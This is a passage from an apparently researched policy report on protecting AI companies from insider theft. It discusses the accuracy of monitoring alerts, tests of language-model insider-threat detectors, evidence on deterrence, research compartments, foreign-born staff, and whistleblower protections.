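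The committee also noted that doctors sometimes screen healthy people with imperfect tests, but usually have a more accurate second test for anyone who tests positive. The polygraph has no such second test, but computer monitoring often does, because an analyst can check whether the employee actually copied a file and whether anyone approved it. Suppose that in the example of 5,000 staff, this check clears 95% of the innocent people flagged and confirms 80% of the spies flagged. The 53 flags would shrink to about five, almost half of them correct. The low accuracy of first alerts is therefore a strong reason not to act on them alone, but a weaker reason to do without them. The second check works well only if there is something definite to find, such as a copied file. If the alert was for an unusual pattern of messages, the analyst may be no more certain after checking.

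Although the committee criticised polygraphs, field reports and indirect evidence led it to think they might deter some spies and lead others to confess. This benefit depends on people believing that the test works. But if officials believe it too, they may relax other precautions. Congress told the Department of Energy to revise its polygraph programme in light of the study. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the programme to abolishing polygraph screening.

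### How far tests on simulated companies can be trusted

Companies rarely share records of what their employees do, so most researchers use invented ones. The best-known set comes from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division. One version simulates 18 months at an organisation with 2,000 employees, 99 of whom steal information or sabotage computers. That is almost 5% of the staff, about 80 times the share in the example of 5,000 staff.

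Some tests use a version of the data in which malicious behaviour is even more common. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) tested two language models in sequence on this version of the data. The first rated short stretches of an employee's activity on 17 signs of risk, such as unusual file access. The second read the ratings in order and decided which stretches were malicious. In separate trials, a single model judged the raw records in one step. Without any worked examples, it scored at best about 31% on F1, which combines the share of threats caught with the share of flags that are correct. The two-step method did better, and beat an earlier language-model system by 11.4 percentage points.

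These figures don't show how the method would perform on an ordinary workforce. Alghamdi and colleagues tested it on 9,571 stretches of activity, 46% of them malicious, and all from the records of the 99 malicious employees. The test therefore didn't measure how often the method would wrongly flag the 1,901 innocent employees. The researchers acknowledge that the scores reflect their sample and not the full data. If a detector caught 90% of malicious activity and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, about 88% of its flags would be correct in their sample, but less than 1% would be correct if only one stretch in 1,000 were malicious.

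A smaller test used a more realistic share of threats. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) tested two language models on 385 computer log messages, four of which showed an insider threat. Both models found all four in each of three runs, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 also flagged about 10% of the harmless messages, and GPT-4o flagged about 44%. Only 9% of Sonnet's flags and 2% of GPT-4o's were right. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector, since a program that flagged nothing would have been 99% accurate on this test, compared with 90% for Sonnet. Sonnet had written the test messages, which may have made its task easier.

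*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested whether ten models could find a disgruntled employee and a malicious one among dozens of innocent colleagues at an imaginary company over 51 simulated days. All ten models found both. Eight of them also wrongly flagged about one person in 48 during an earlier period when nobody was doing anything wrong. At a company with 5,000 staff, that rate would put about 100 innocent people under suspicion. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 of the 48, yet its final verdicts scored as well as those of most other models, so a company that chose a model by its final score alone could overlook a very high rate of false alarms.

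The most worrying mistake in Flynt's test was to suspect a victim. The malicious employee telephoned a colleague, and soon afterwards somebody logged in to the colleague's account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight classified the colleague as a suspect. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 worked out that someone else was using the account, partly because the colleague's normal work had continued that day. If an outside hacker used an engineer's account at an AI company, the same mistake could lead the company to suspend the engineer and stop looking for the hacker.

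Flynt's company also had a careless employee who put a password in shared code. The main system missed this employee because it required two warning signs before investigating anyone, and Flynt added a separate scan for exposed passwords. A threshold that works for catching spies may miss careless employees.

Detectors tend to score worse on more realistic simulations. According to Flynt, existing detection methods averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on the CERT data but 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer dataset in which AI agents play the employees. *Chimera* (2025), which introduced ChimeraLog, describes the timing of activity in the CERT data as fairly normal but the content of its logs as lacking meaning. Another dataset, TWOS, records real people, but they were competing in a contest and were active around the clock. Since scores differ this much between two simulated companies, they are a poor guide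 to how a detector would perform at a real one.

Newer AI systems would probably do better than most of those tested, which were small or are now well behind the best. They can read more of the record and should make fewer mistakes about who was using an account. But if an honest engineer and a thief both download the same files at midnight for what looks like the same project, the records may not contain enough information for even a better system to tell them apart.

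A company could get much better evidence by testing its own system. It could ask trusted employees to stage thefts, mix the records of those thefts with records of normal work, and count how many thefts and how many innocent people the software flagged. It could publish both counts without revealing how the system works.

### Does being watched make people more honest?

The best evidence that monitoring can deter theft comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five American chains that introduced software to detect theft by waiters. The software flagged suspicious changes to bills in a weekly report to managers. Restaurants got it at different times, apparently for reasons unrelated to how much their staff stole, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with those that didn't have it yet.

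The theft that the software could identify fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by about $2,975 a week, or 7%, which suggests that waiters sold more, stole less in ways the software couldn't identify, or both. Most of the change came from existing workers behaving differently, not from thieves leaving. This is strong evidence for a narrow kind of monitoring, in which software examined sales records and nobody had to read the waiters' messages.

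People respond to monitoring in different ways. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analysed an experiment at a telephone fundraising company with 16 call centres. Callers earned more if they reported more donations, so they had a reason to invent some. The company secretly varied how many false donations it reported back to the callers and their supervisors. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* gives the number of employees as 768.

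Many of the employees cheated more when the company seemed to be checking less, but a substantial number didn't change their behaviour at all. In its summary of the experiment, Innovation Growth Lab reports that those who took advantage tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring. It puts the difference in response between the two groups at 78%, measured by the ratio of false to genuine donations. So checks restrain some people, and how a company treats its staff may affect how many would cheat without them.

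Other research finds that monitoring can make behaviour worse. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples from 63 studies. The table gives its results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where zero means no relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
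| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 |

Counterproductive behaviour includes wasting time online and breaking workplace rules. Its correlation of 0.09 with monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. Ten of the 11 samples also came from ordinary workplaces, where employers may introduce monitoring because staff are already misbehaving. The result is therefore weak evidence that monitoring causes misconduct. It still counts against the view that general monitoring noticeably reduces misconduct, because a large benefit should have shown up.

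*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that gives better evidence about cause. The researchers gave 200 American employees a series of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Those employees were more likely to cheat, felt less responsible for their own behaviour, and were more likely to hold the person in charge responsible. The effect was weaker when the organisers treated people respectfully and paid them the promised reward. The article doesn't give the size of the effect. An earlier survey of just over 100 employees also found that monitored staff broke more rules, but like most of the studies that Siegel and colleagues combined, it can't show whether monitoring was the cause.

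Monitoring can also fail to reduce theft while making other behavior worse. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a field experiment, researchers hired students to identify euro coins. About 10% stole some, and monitoring the quality of their work had no effect on theft. It improved their work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, and it made them less punctual. Because the monitoring wasn't aimed at theft, this is stronger evidence against a general deterrent effect than against watching for theft.

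Giving people a choice about being monitored may help. Human Resources Online's *When being seen matters* reports an experiment by the National University of Singapore's business school with more than 34,000 people in nine countries. People behaved more honestly when they could choose to be monitored, and over 85% agreed to it. A company can't make security logs optional, but it can ask staff what the logs should cover and explain why it keeps them.

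These results can be partly reconciled. Thiel and colleagues note that the studies favourable to monitoring tend to involve a specific offence and a quick response, as when a shop assistant knows that a camera will catch them stealing. Both the restaurant software and a log of who copies a weight file fit that description. A system that gives every employee a general risk score is more like the surveillance that seems to make people resentful or careless.

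None of the experiments tested monitoring on spies. A waiter may steal a few dollars a week and can stop when the risk goes up, but someone stealing model weights might have to do it only once, for a large reward or because of a threat. The evidence is therefore little reason to expect monitoring to deter a government-backed agent.

### Supporting staff as a form of prevention

A company can also try to give people fewer reasons to harm it. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Perl and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute recommended fair pay, flexible hours, help with personal problems, and managers who are attentive to what their staff need. They argued that relying heavily on restrictions and punishment can alienate employees and make insider threats worse.

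In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017), Moore and colleagues examined three well-known incidents and found that the insiders had felt poorly supported, though not extremely so. They then surveyed people responsible for insider-threat programmes. Organisations whose employees felt better supported reported less deliberate misbehaviour. Misbehaviour was more weakly related to how fairly organisations treated their staff. Both results were statistically significant, but only 23 of about 90 organisations took part.

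This evidence is weak. Organisations with few problems may be more willing to answer such a survey, and employers may find it easier to treat staff well when they are honest. Moore and colleagues said they couldn't generalise from the survey or tell whether support caused the better behaviour. They also built a simulation in which support reduced incidents and investigation costs, but they called some of its assumptions arguable. They still considered traditional security necessary.

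Still, support can be worthwhile even if it prevents very few thefts, because it also helps employees who were never likely to steal. If a company offers debt advice to 500 employees and only one was ever likely to sell a secret, the other 499 get some useful advice, whereas investigating all 500 to find that person would harm or at least annoy the rest. Support should help most with employees who become angry or desperate after joining, and least with an agent who took the job to steal.

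### Keeping logs but opening them only for cause

Monitoring records are useful even if they never produce a correct alert, which gives defenders of monitoring a good reply to the base-rate problem. After a theft, a company needs to know what the thief took, when they took it and whose account they used. It can then close the route the thief used, judge how much damage to expect and give investigators evidence. A company without records may not learn which version of a model was stolen.

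This reply is sound, but it justifies much less than close monitoring. A detector has to pick out a thief among thousands of people before anyone knows a crime has happened, while a log only has to be complete, accurate and still available when someone needs it. The company can collect logs automatically and forbid anyone to read them without a specific reason, such as a leaked document, a warning from an intelligence agency or an unapproved copy of the weights.

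Waiting for a reason to investigate also makes the results far more reliable. Suppose a secret document appears at a rival, and one of the six people who opened it must have leaked it. If the company uses the detector from the earlier example on those six, it will flag an average of 0.9 guilty people and 0.05 innocent ones, so about 95% of its flags will be right, compared with 5% when it scored all 5,000 staff.

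Some companies already separate keeping records from reading them. Thiel and colleagues describe Symphony, a messaging service for financial firms, which lets managers monitor conversations only as far as record-keeping and the law require. Its guidelines prevent surveillance without a strong justification. An AI company could be stricter and leave private messages out of its monitoring, because investigators could answer most questions about a stolen model from a log of who opened, copied or changed sensitive files, although the log would help less if someone stole ideas.

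Logs can help a company prevent a second theft after it identifies the thief, and employees who know about the logs have some reason not to steal in the first place. The main objection is that identifying a thief a month after the damage is done is a poor substitute for stopping the theft. Companies also have to keep logs long enough, since Google needed old network records to find Linwei Ding's earlier uploads.

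A quiet theft is harder to catch because the company may never have a reason to look. The company can partly address this by setting automatic alerts on the weights themselves and investigating any unexplained copy. If 20 people can copy the file and the company approves ten copies a month, a security team can check every copy against the list of approvals in a few minutes a week, without giving anyone a risk score.

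## Effects on research and on foreign-born staff

Checking who copied the weights takes so little time that it should hardly affect research. Limiting who may know an idea can hinder research much more, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply for insights than for weights at the two highest security levels. AI companies haven't published measurements of this effect, so the best evidence comes from other secret or closely watched workplaces.

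### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that workers know only what their own jobs required. The physicist Richard Feynman later described how this slowed the work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Young technicians there ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months, then nine in the three months after the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, got permission to tell them. This is one man's anecdote about a small group, and practice may explain some of the improvement. But Feynman recalled that the technicians began inventing better methods once they understood the purpose.

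Secrecy also created a danger at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where another part of the project enriched uranium. Staff there didn't know that storing too much uranium together, especially in water, could start a chain reaction. A visiting physicist noticed the problem, and the Army let Feynman explain it to the plant's engineers. An AI company could make a similar mistake if the people who test a model for dangerous abilities don't know how their colleagues trained it.

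Los Alamos was more open internally than most of the Manhattan Project, because Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let its scientists discuss one another's work. This openness probably helped them solve the hardest design problems, but it also meant that two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, could tell the Soviet Union a great deal about the plutonium bomb. Stricter limits on sharing information at Oak Ridge did not stop George Koval, a Soviet agent whose job monitoring radiation took him around much of the site.

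Historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Fuchs confessed in 1950, more than four years after the war, and the public did not learn about Seborer until 2019. Fuchs was a German-born British citizen whom the Americans had accepted because Britain vouched for him. The other three were born in the United States, as was George Koval, who spied at other Manhattan Project sites. A ban on foreigners would have kept out one of these five spies, along with many of the project's best physicists.

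The Manhattan Project built a bomb in about three years despite strict secrecy, so such secrecy does not make fast research impossible. Nobody can say how much faster the work would have gone with fewer limits on sharing information between teams, or how much more the spies would have learned.

Secrecy also stops outsiders from building on an idea. The economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view, but they also held back later inventions that would have built on them. AI companies already keep most of their best methods from outsiders, so they and the public already miss out on inventions that would build on those methods. New compartments inside a company would similarly make it harder for employees to build on each other's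 work.

### Weapons laboratories after the Wen Ho Lee case

In March 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist whom investigators suspected of giving China a warhead design. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data, but never with giving anything to China. After about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. Lee had copied secret weapons codes to an unsecured network and portable tapes, but controls on copying would have dealt with that problem no matter which employee did it.

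Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to apply for jobs at the weapons laboratories, and managers reported fewer Asian applicants. Technology companies were also hiring heavily at the time, so the case may not explain the whole decline. In 2002 a commission chaired by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, warned that the Department of Energy's security practices could damage its science and its security.

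A false alarm can also be expensive. In July 2004 Los Alamos stopped almost all its work after two disks of secret data were reported missing and a laser injured a student's eye. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed and the inventory was wrong. Some work took months to restart, and estimates of the total cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million. Safety problems contributed to the shutdown, so bad record-keeping caused only part of that cost.

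### Watching people who experiment

Siegel and colleagues found almost no average link between monitoring and performance, but research is harder to measure than most office work. An employer can count the calls someone answers, but a researcher may spend six months on an idea that fails and then have one that changes the field.

An experiment by Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School suggests how monitoring might discourage new ideas. At a mobile-phone factory in China, he put curtains around some production lines so that managers could not easily watch them. Output on those lines rose by 10% to 15%. Workers had been hiding faster methods from managers to avoid having to explain them. Factory work differs from AI research, and managers could still see how much the workers produced. But if people who are being watched prefer methods they won't have to justify, the effect could be worse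 in a laboratory that depends on unusual experiments. Logging access to weights should have little of this effect, because it doesn't record how someone works on an idea.

### How many AI researchers come from abroad

Security rules that deter foreign-born staff could do particular harm in AI. According to Just Security, CSET estimated that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023.

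The largest recent count, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), covers more than 10,000 researchers whose papers were accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these researchers, 57% had earned their first degree in China and 13% in the United States. Among those working in the United States, the share with first degrees from China had risen by four percentage points since 2022. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the 2022 share at 38%, so it is now about 42%.

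These figures do not show how many staff at AI companies are Chinese citizens. Many conference authors work at universities, and a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality. Someone who studied in Beijing may now be an American citizen, while a Chinese citizen who came to the United States for college counts as American-educated.

Figures for the companies are patchier. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article, cites The Economist's finding that 15% of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. All 11 researchers whom Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Those 11 were star recruits, so they are a poor guide to the rest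 of Meta's staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born, but the companies don't publish the numbers needed to check this.

### What happened under the China Initiative

In February 2022 the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, which had covered universities and research institutions as well as defence and intelligence targets. MIT Technology Review found that about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by late 2021. That figure understates the strength of the cases, because many of those not convicted were in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

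The China Initiative did catch people who stole or tried to steal technology. Juries convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who targeted aircraft-engine designs, and Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole secret formulas for drink-can coatings. Although Xu's plot failed, these convictions count against Thorp's (2022) claim in *The China Initiative must end* that the programme found little or no evidence of trade secrets reaching China.

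Prosecutors fared much worse in their cases against academics. They charged about two dozen, most of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Many cases were about failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs, not theft. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. A jury did convict Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences.

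*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had received federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages may be too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. Many of those who had thought about leaving may also stay, because leaving is much harder than considering it.

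Xie and his colleagues also used the addresses on more than 2.3 million papers to track where scientists worked. In the version they published later, the number of Chinese-descended scientists leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The increase was well under way before 2018, so the China Initiative can't have caused all of it. The government also tightened student visas in 2018 and 2020, the pandemic disrupted travel, and Chinese universities had more money to offer.

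During the same years, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, was separately investigating undisclosed foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that after those investigations began, scientists who had collaborated with China published less in the life sciences and their work had less impact. Its researchers also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom said their research had suffered. The NIH had suspended funding for two of them for several years, which would reduce any scientist's output. NIH director Monica Bertagnolli later acknowledged "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues, according to *Pandora's Box*.

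The China Initiative can fairly be blamed for the failed prosecutions. It probably explains some of the fear too, but the surveys and migration figures can't separate its effect from those of the NIH investigations, visa rules and better jobs in China. They also can't show how many thefts the programme deterred.

### Foreign ties that a company should not ignore

In October 2026, *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (Casiano, 2026) reported that advocacy groups considered foreign nationals at companies such as OpenAI and Google a national security threat. Their concern is based on more than a guess about loyalty, because governments do use people's ties to their country of origin. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, gathered background information for Chinese intelligence on eight possible recruits, all naturalised American citizens from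 China or Taiwan. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered agent.

Governments can also put pressure on employees through their relatives. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign that brought an elderly man from China to New Jersey to persuade his son to go home. The campaign had nothing to do with technology, but a government could use the same method to obtain secrets. A company that refuses to discuss family ties for fear of seeming prejudiced may leave a threatened engineer without help.

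A ban on Chinese citizens would have missed the eight Americans on Ji's list. A rule based on ancestry would have covered them, but also a very large number of people whom nobody had tried to recruit.

### Screening by nationality or by access

Invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, 15% of them Chinese citizens, and 200 people with the same mix of nationalities can copy the weights. Suppose also that 0.5% of the Chinese citizens and 0.1% of the others are compromised. The company would then have eight compromised employees on average.

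| | Screen all Chinese citizens | Screen everyone who can copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 750 | 200 |
| Compromised employees among them | 3.75 | 0.32 |
| Share of all compromised employees covered | 47% | 4% |
| Share of compromised employees who can copy the weights covered | 47% | 100% |

In this example, Chinese citizens are five times as likely as other staff to be compromised, but a nationality rule still covers fewer than half of the people who might steal the weights. If Chinese citizens were 20 times as likely to be compromised, the rule would still miss 22% of potential thieves. More than 99% of the people the rule covers in the example are innocent.

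To protect its research insights, the company could screen everyone who knows its most important methods, but that group might be several times larger than the group with access to the weights. Compartments would reduce the number of people who need screening, which is another reason to use them.

Even when a lab decides whom to vet by their level of access, it is still worth asking those staff about foreign ties. Just Security proposes a deeper review of foreign contacts for staff who use unreleased models or test the models' weapons and hacking abilities. For the most sensitive jobs, it suggests adapting government clearance guidelines, which consider foreign influence alongside financial weakness. If a review found that an engineer's parent was being threatened, the lab might temporarily excuse the engineer from work that involves copying model weights.

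Some existing export rules depend on nationality. A company may need a licence to give a foreign employee controlled technology inside the United States, as if it were sending the technology to that person's country. Licences take time, and the government's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals access to technical data about weapons. Just Security therefore accepts that a company may need to exclude some staff from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, but argues against excluding them from models in general.

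The government can vet an AI company without excluding it for recruiting widely. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance allowed the company to support classified work but did not clear every engineer, so Anthropic still had to decide who could see what.

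### Why AI researchers leave, stay away or lose access

Most Chinese researchers already established in American AI have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones (fewer than two a year), and three had gone elsewhere. But one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, so even a small loss can matter a great deal.

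Fewer newcomers seem to be arriving. The Carnegie study found that the share of Chinese-educated researchers who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. According to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), China's share of all researchers studied rose from 27% to 41%, while the American share fell from 46% to 34%. These changes do not mean that many people left the United States. Nearly half of China's gain would have happened even if Chinese-educated researchers had stayed home at the 2022 rate, because there were more of them.

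Carnegie's researchers attribute the higher share staying in China to better jobs there and tighter American visa rules. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new Chinese visa for scientists and generous research grants, at a time when the Trump administration was making it harder to hire foreign researchers. CNA's commentary *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) argues that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. A company's internal security rules have little effect on these trends, because most of the people concerned never worked for it.

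Many of China's best AI researchers never left the country. The Hoover Institution studied 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers and found that more than half had never had an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China. Gentler treatment at American companies might have kept some of those who returned, but it would not have affected those who never left.

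Security and foreign policy have contributed to some departures. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China accounted for about 40% of his decision. He did not blame monitoring, and he stayed with an American company. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) lists American scrutiny of China as one reason academics have left, along with uncertain funding and larger research budgets in China.

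The best-documented exclusion of foreign staff is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which cut off Anthropic's foreign employees along with its customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that the government was worried about a way around one model's safeguards, so the order was not a response to insider theft. Just Security cites a report that officials had also considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

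Very little evidence exists on how many AI researchers have left or turned down a job because of a company's vetting or monitoring. Companies could find out by asking people who decline offers or resign how much security rules mattered compared with visas, pay and family. A fall in accepted offers among Chinese researchers after a company tightened its rules would be stronger evidence, especially if competitors facing the same visa policy saw no such fall.

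## Whistleblowing, legal limits and oversight of the monitors

An employee who sends a regulator proof of a rushed safety test can leave the same traces as a spy who sends a training method to a rival. Both open a document, copy part of it and contact someone outside the company. Software that looks for unusual access or outgoing files may flag either of them, because the records don't show their motives.

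Monitoring may catch whistleblowers more easily than spies. A trained spy expects monitoring and tries to avoid it, but an engineer who has never reported anything may write to a lawyer from a work laptop. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not confidential because she had sent them from a work account after her employer warned staff that it might read them.

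Anonymous reporting lines have a similar weakness. OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that it has no access to metadata that could identify someone who reports anonymously. But if a company records which websites employees visit or what is on their screens, those records could show who opened the reporting form.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The report cited one person with knowledge of the situation, and it wasn't clear what either man was accused of leaking.

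Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises Aschenbrenner's own account, given in June. He says OpenAI formally warned him for sending board members his memo about the company's weak protection against foreign theft. Months later, he says, it fired him over a different document, about safety and security, which he had shared with outside researchers. He says such sharing was normal at the time and that he had removed anything sensitive. He says OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he considered already public, and told him he would have received only a warning if he had not sent the security memo.

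OpenAI did not respond to Transformer. In July 2024 a spokesperson told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

Aschenbrenner agrees that he shared a document outside OpenAI. He and the company disagree about whether the document was sensitive and why he was fired, and access logs can't settle either point. OpenAI's treatment of other employees who had shared similar documents would be useful evidence. If it usually just warned them, his account would be much more credible.

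*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a later dispute that is just as hard to judge from outside. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination.

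### Reporting a danger in California

An older California law lets any employee report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager. Since January 2026, SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, has also protected reports of dangers that may break no law, but only if they come from "covered employees". The definition on FindLaw limits this group to people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

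LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear who counts as a "covered employee". A theft of weights can be a critical safety incident, so the definition might include everyone who works on information security, or courts might limit it to a small safety team. The law excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the $1 million maximum was $10 million before lawmakers weakened the bill.

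An employee can also sue, under rules that are fairly generous to employees. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. If this rule had applied to Aschenbrenner's memo, and he could prove what he says OpenAI told him, the company would have had to show that it would have fired him for the other document alone.

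SB 53 also covers complaints about weak defences against theft. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how they protect unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. The law protects employees who have good reason to think the company is breaking those commitments and report the violation to a manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority. It doesn't protect them for telling a journalist or an outside researcher.

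### European rules, trade secrets and the federal bill

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. In November 2025 the EU also opened an online tool for reporting such breaches securely, according to Transformer.

The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. As OpenAI explains to its European staff, this applies if earlier reports brought no proper action, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law, and it would probably do little for an engineer fired in San Francisco.

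A whistleblower's report may have to include trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer could therefore give the attorney general a confidential test result that contradicts the company's public statements. The immunity would not cover giving the same result to a newspaper, reporting a danger that is legal, or breaking into a restricted folder to get the evidence. It does not stop the company from firing the engineer.

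A federal bill would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass these protections.

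The bill would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability", which it defines as a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. That is close to what Aschenbrenner says he reported. The bill would also protect contractors, and it covers reports of substantial dangers to public safety or national security even if nobody has broken a law. An employee who won a case could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

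In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want several changes. The bill would require an employee who reports a danger to show that the company "failed to appropriately respond", but it doesn't define that standard. It leaves out researchers at independent organisations that test a company's models, and people who go public after official channels fail. It also doesn't stop a company from using an employee's visa against them. An engineer on a work visa who loses their job can also lose the right to stay in the country, so foreign-born staff may have the most to fear from reporting a problem.

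### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise their staff

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for raising concerns. The table draws on OpenAI's January 2026 policy and two assessments by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

| | OpenAI (January 2026) | Anthropic (December 2025) |
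|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Misconduct of any kind and AI safety | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; unpublished policies cover other misconduct |
| People covered | Employees, contractors and others who provide services | Employees, board members and apparently some research partners |
| Who handles reports | Mainly the compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
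| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes, through an outside company's system |
| Checks on the system | No appeal or performance measures described | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

OpenAI's policy covers far more than Anthropic's, but Anthropic promised more clearly to check whether its system works. At both companies, the people who handle reports are employees. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic publicly supported SB 53.

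OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct, but tells staff they may report to outside authorities without informing the company first. So sending the same file could be a firing offence or a protected act, depending on who receives it. An analyst who sees a confidential document leaving the company should find out where it went before treating the sender as a suspect.

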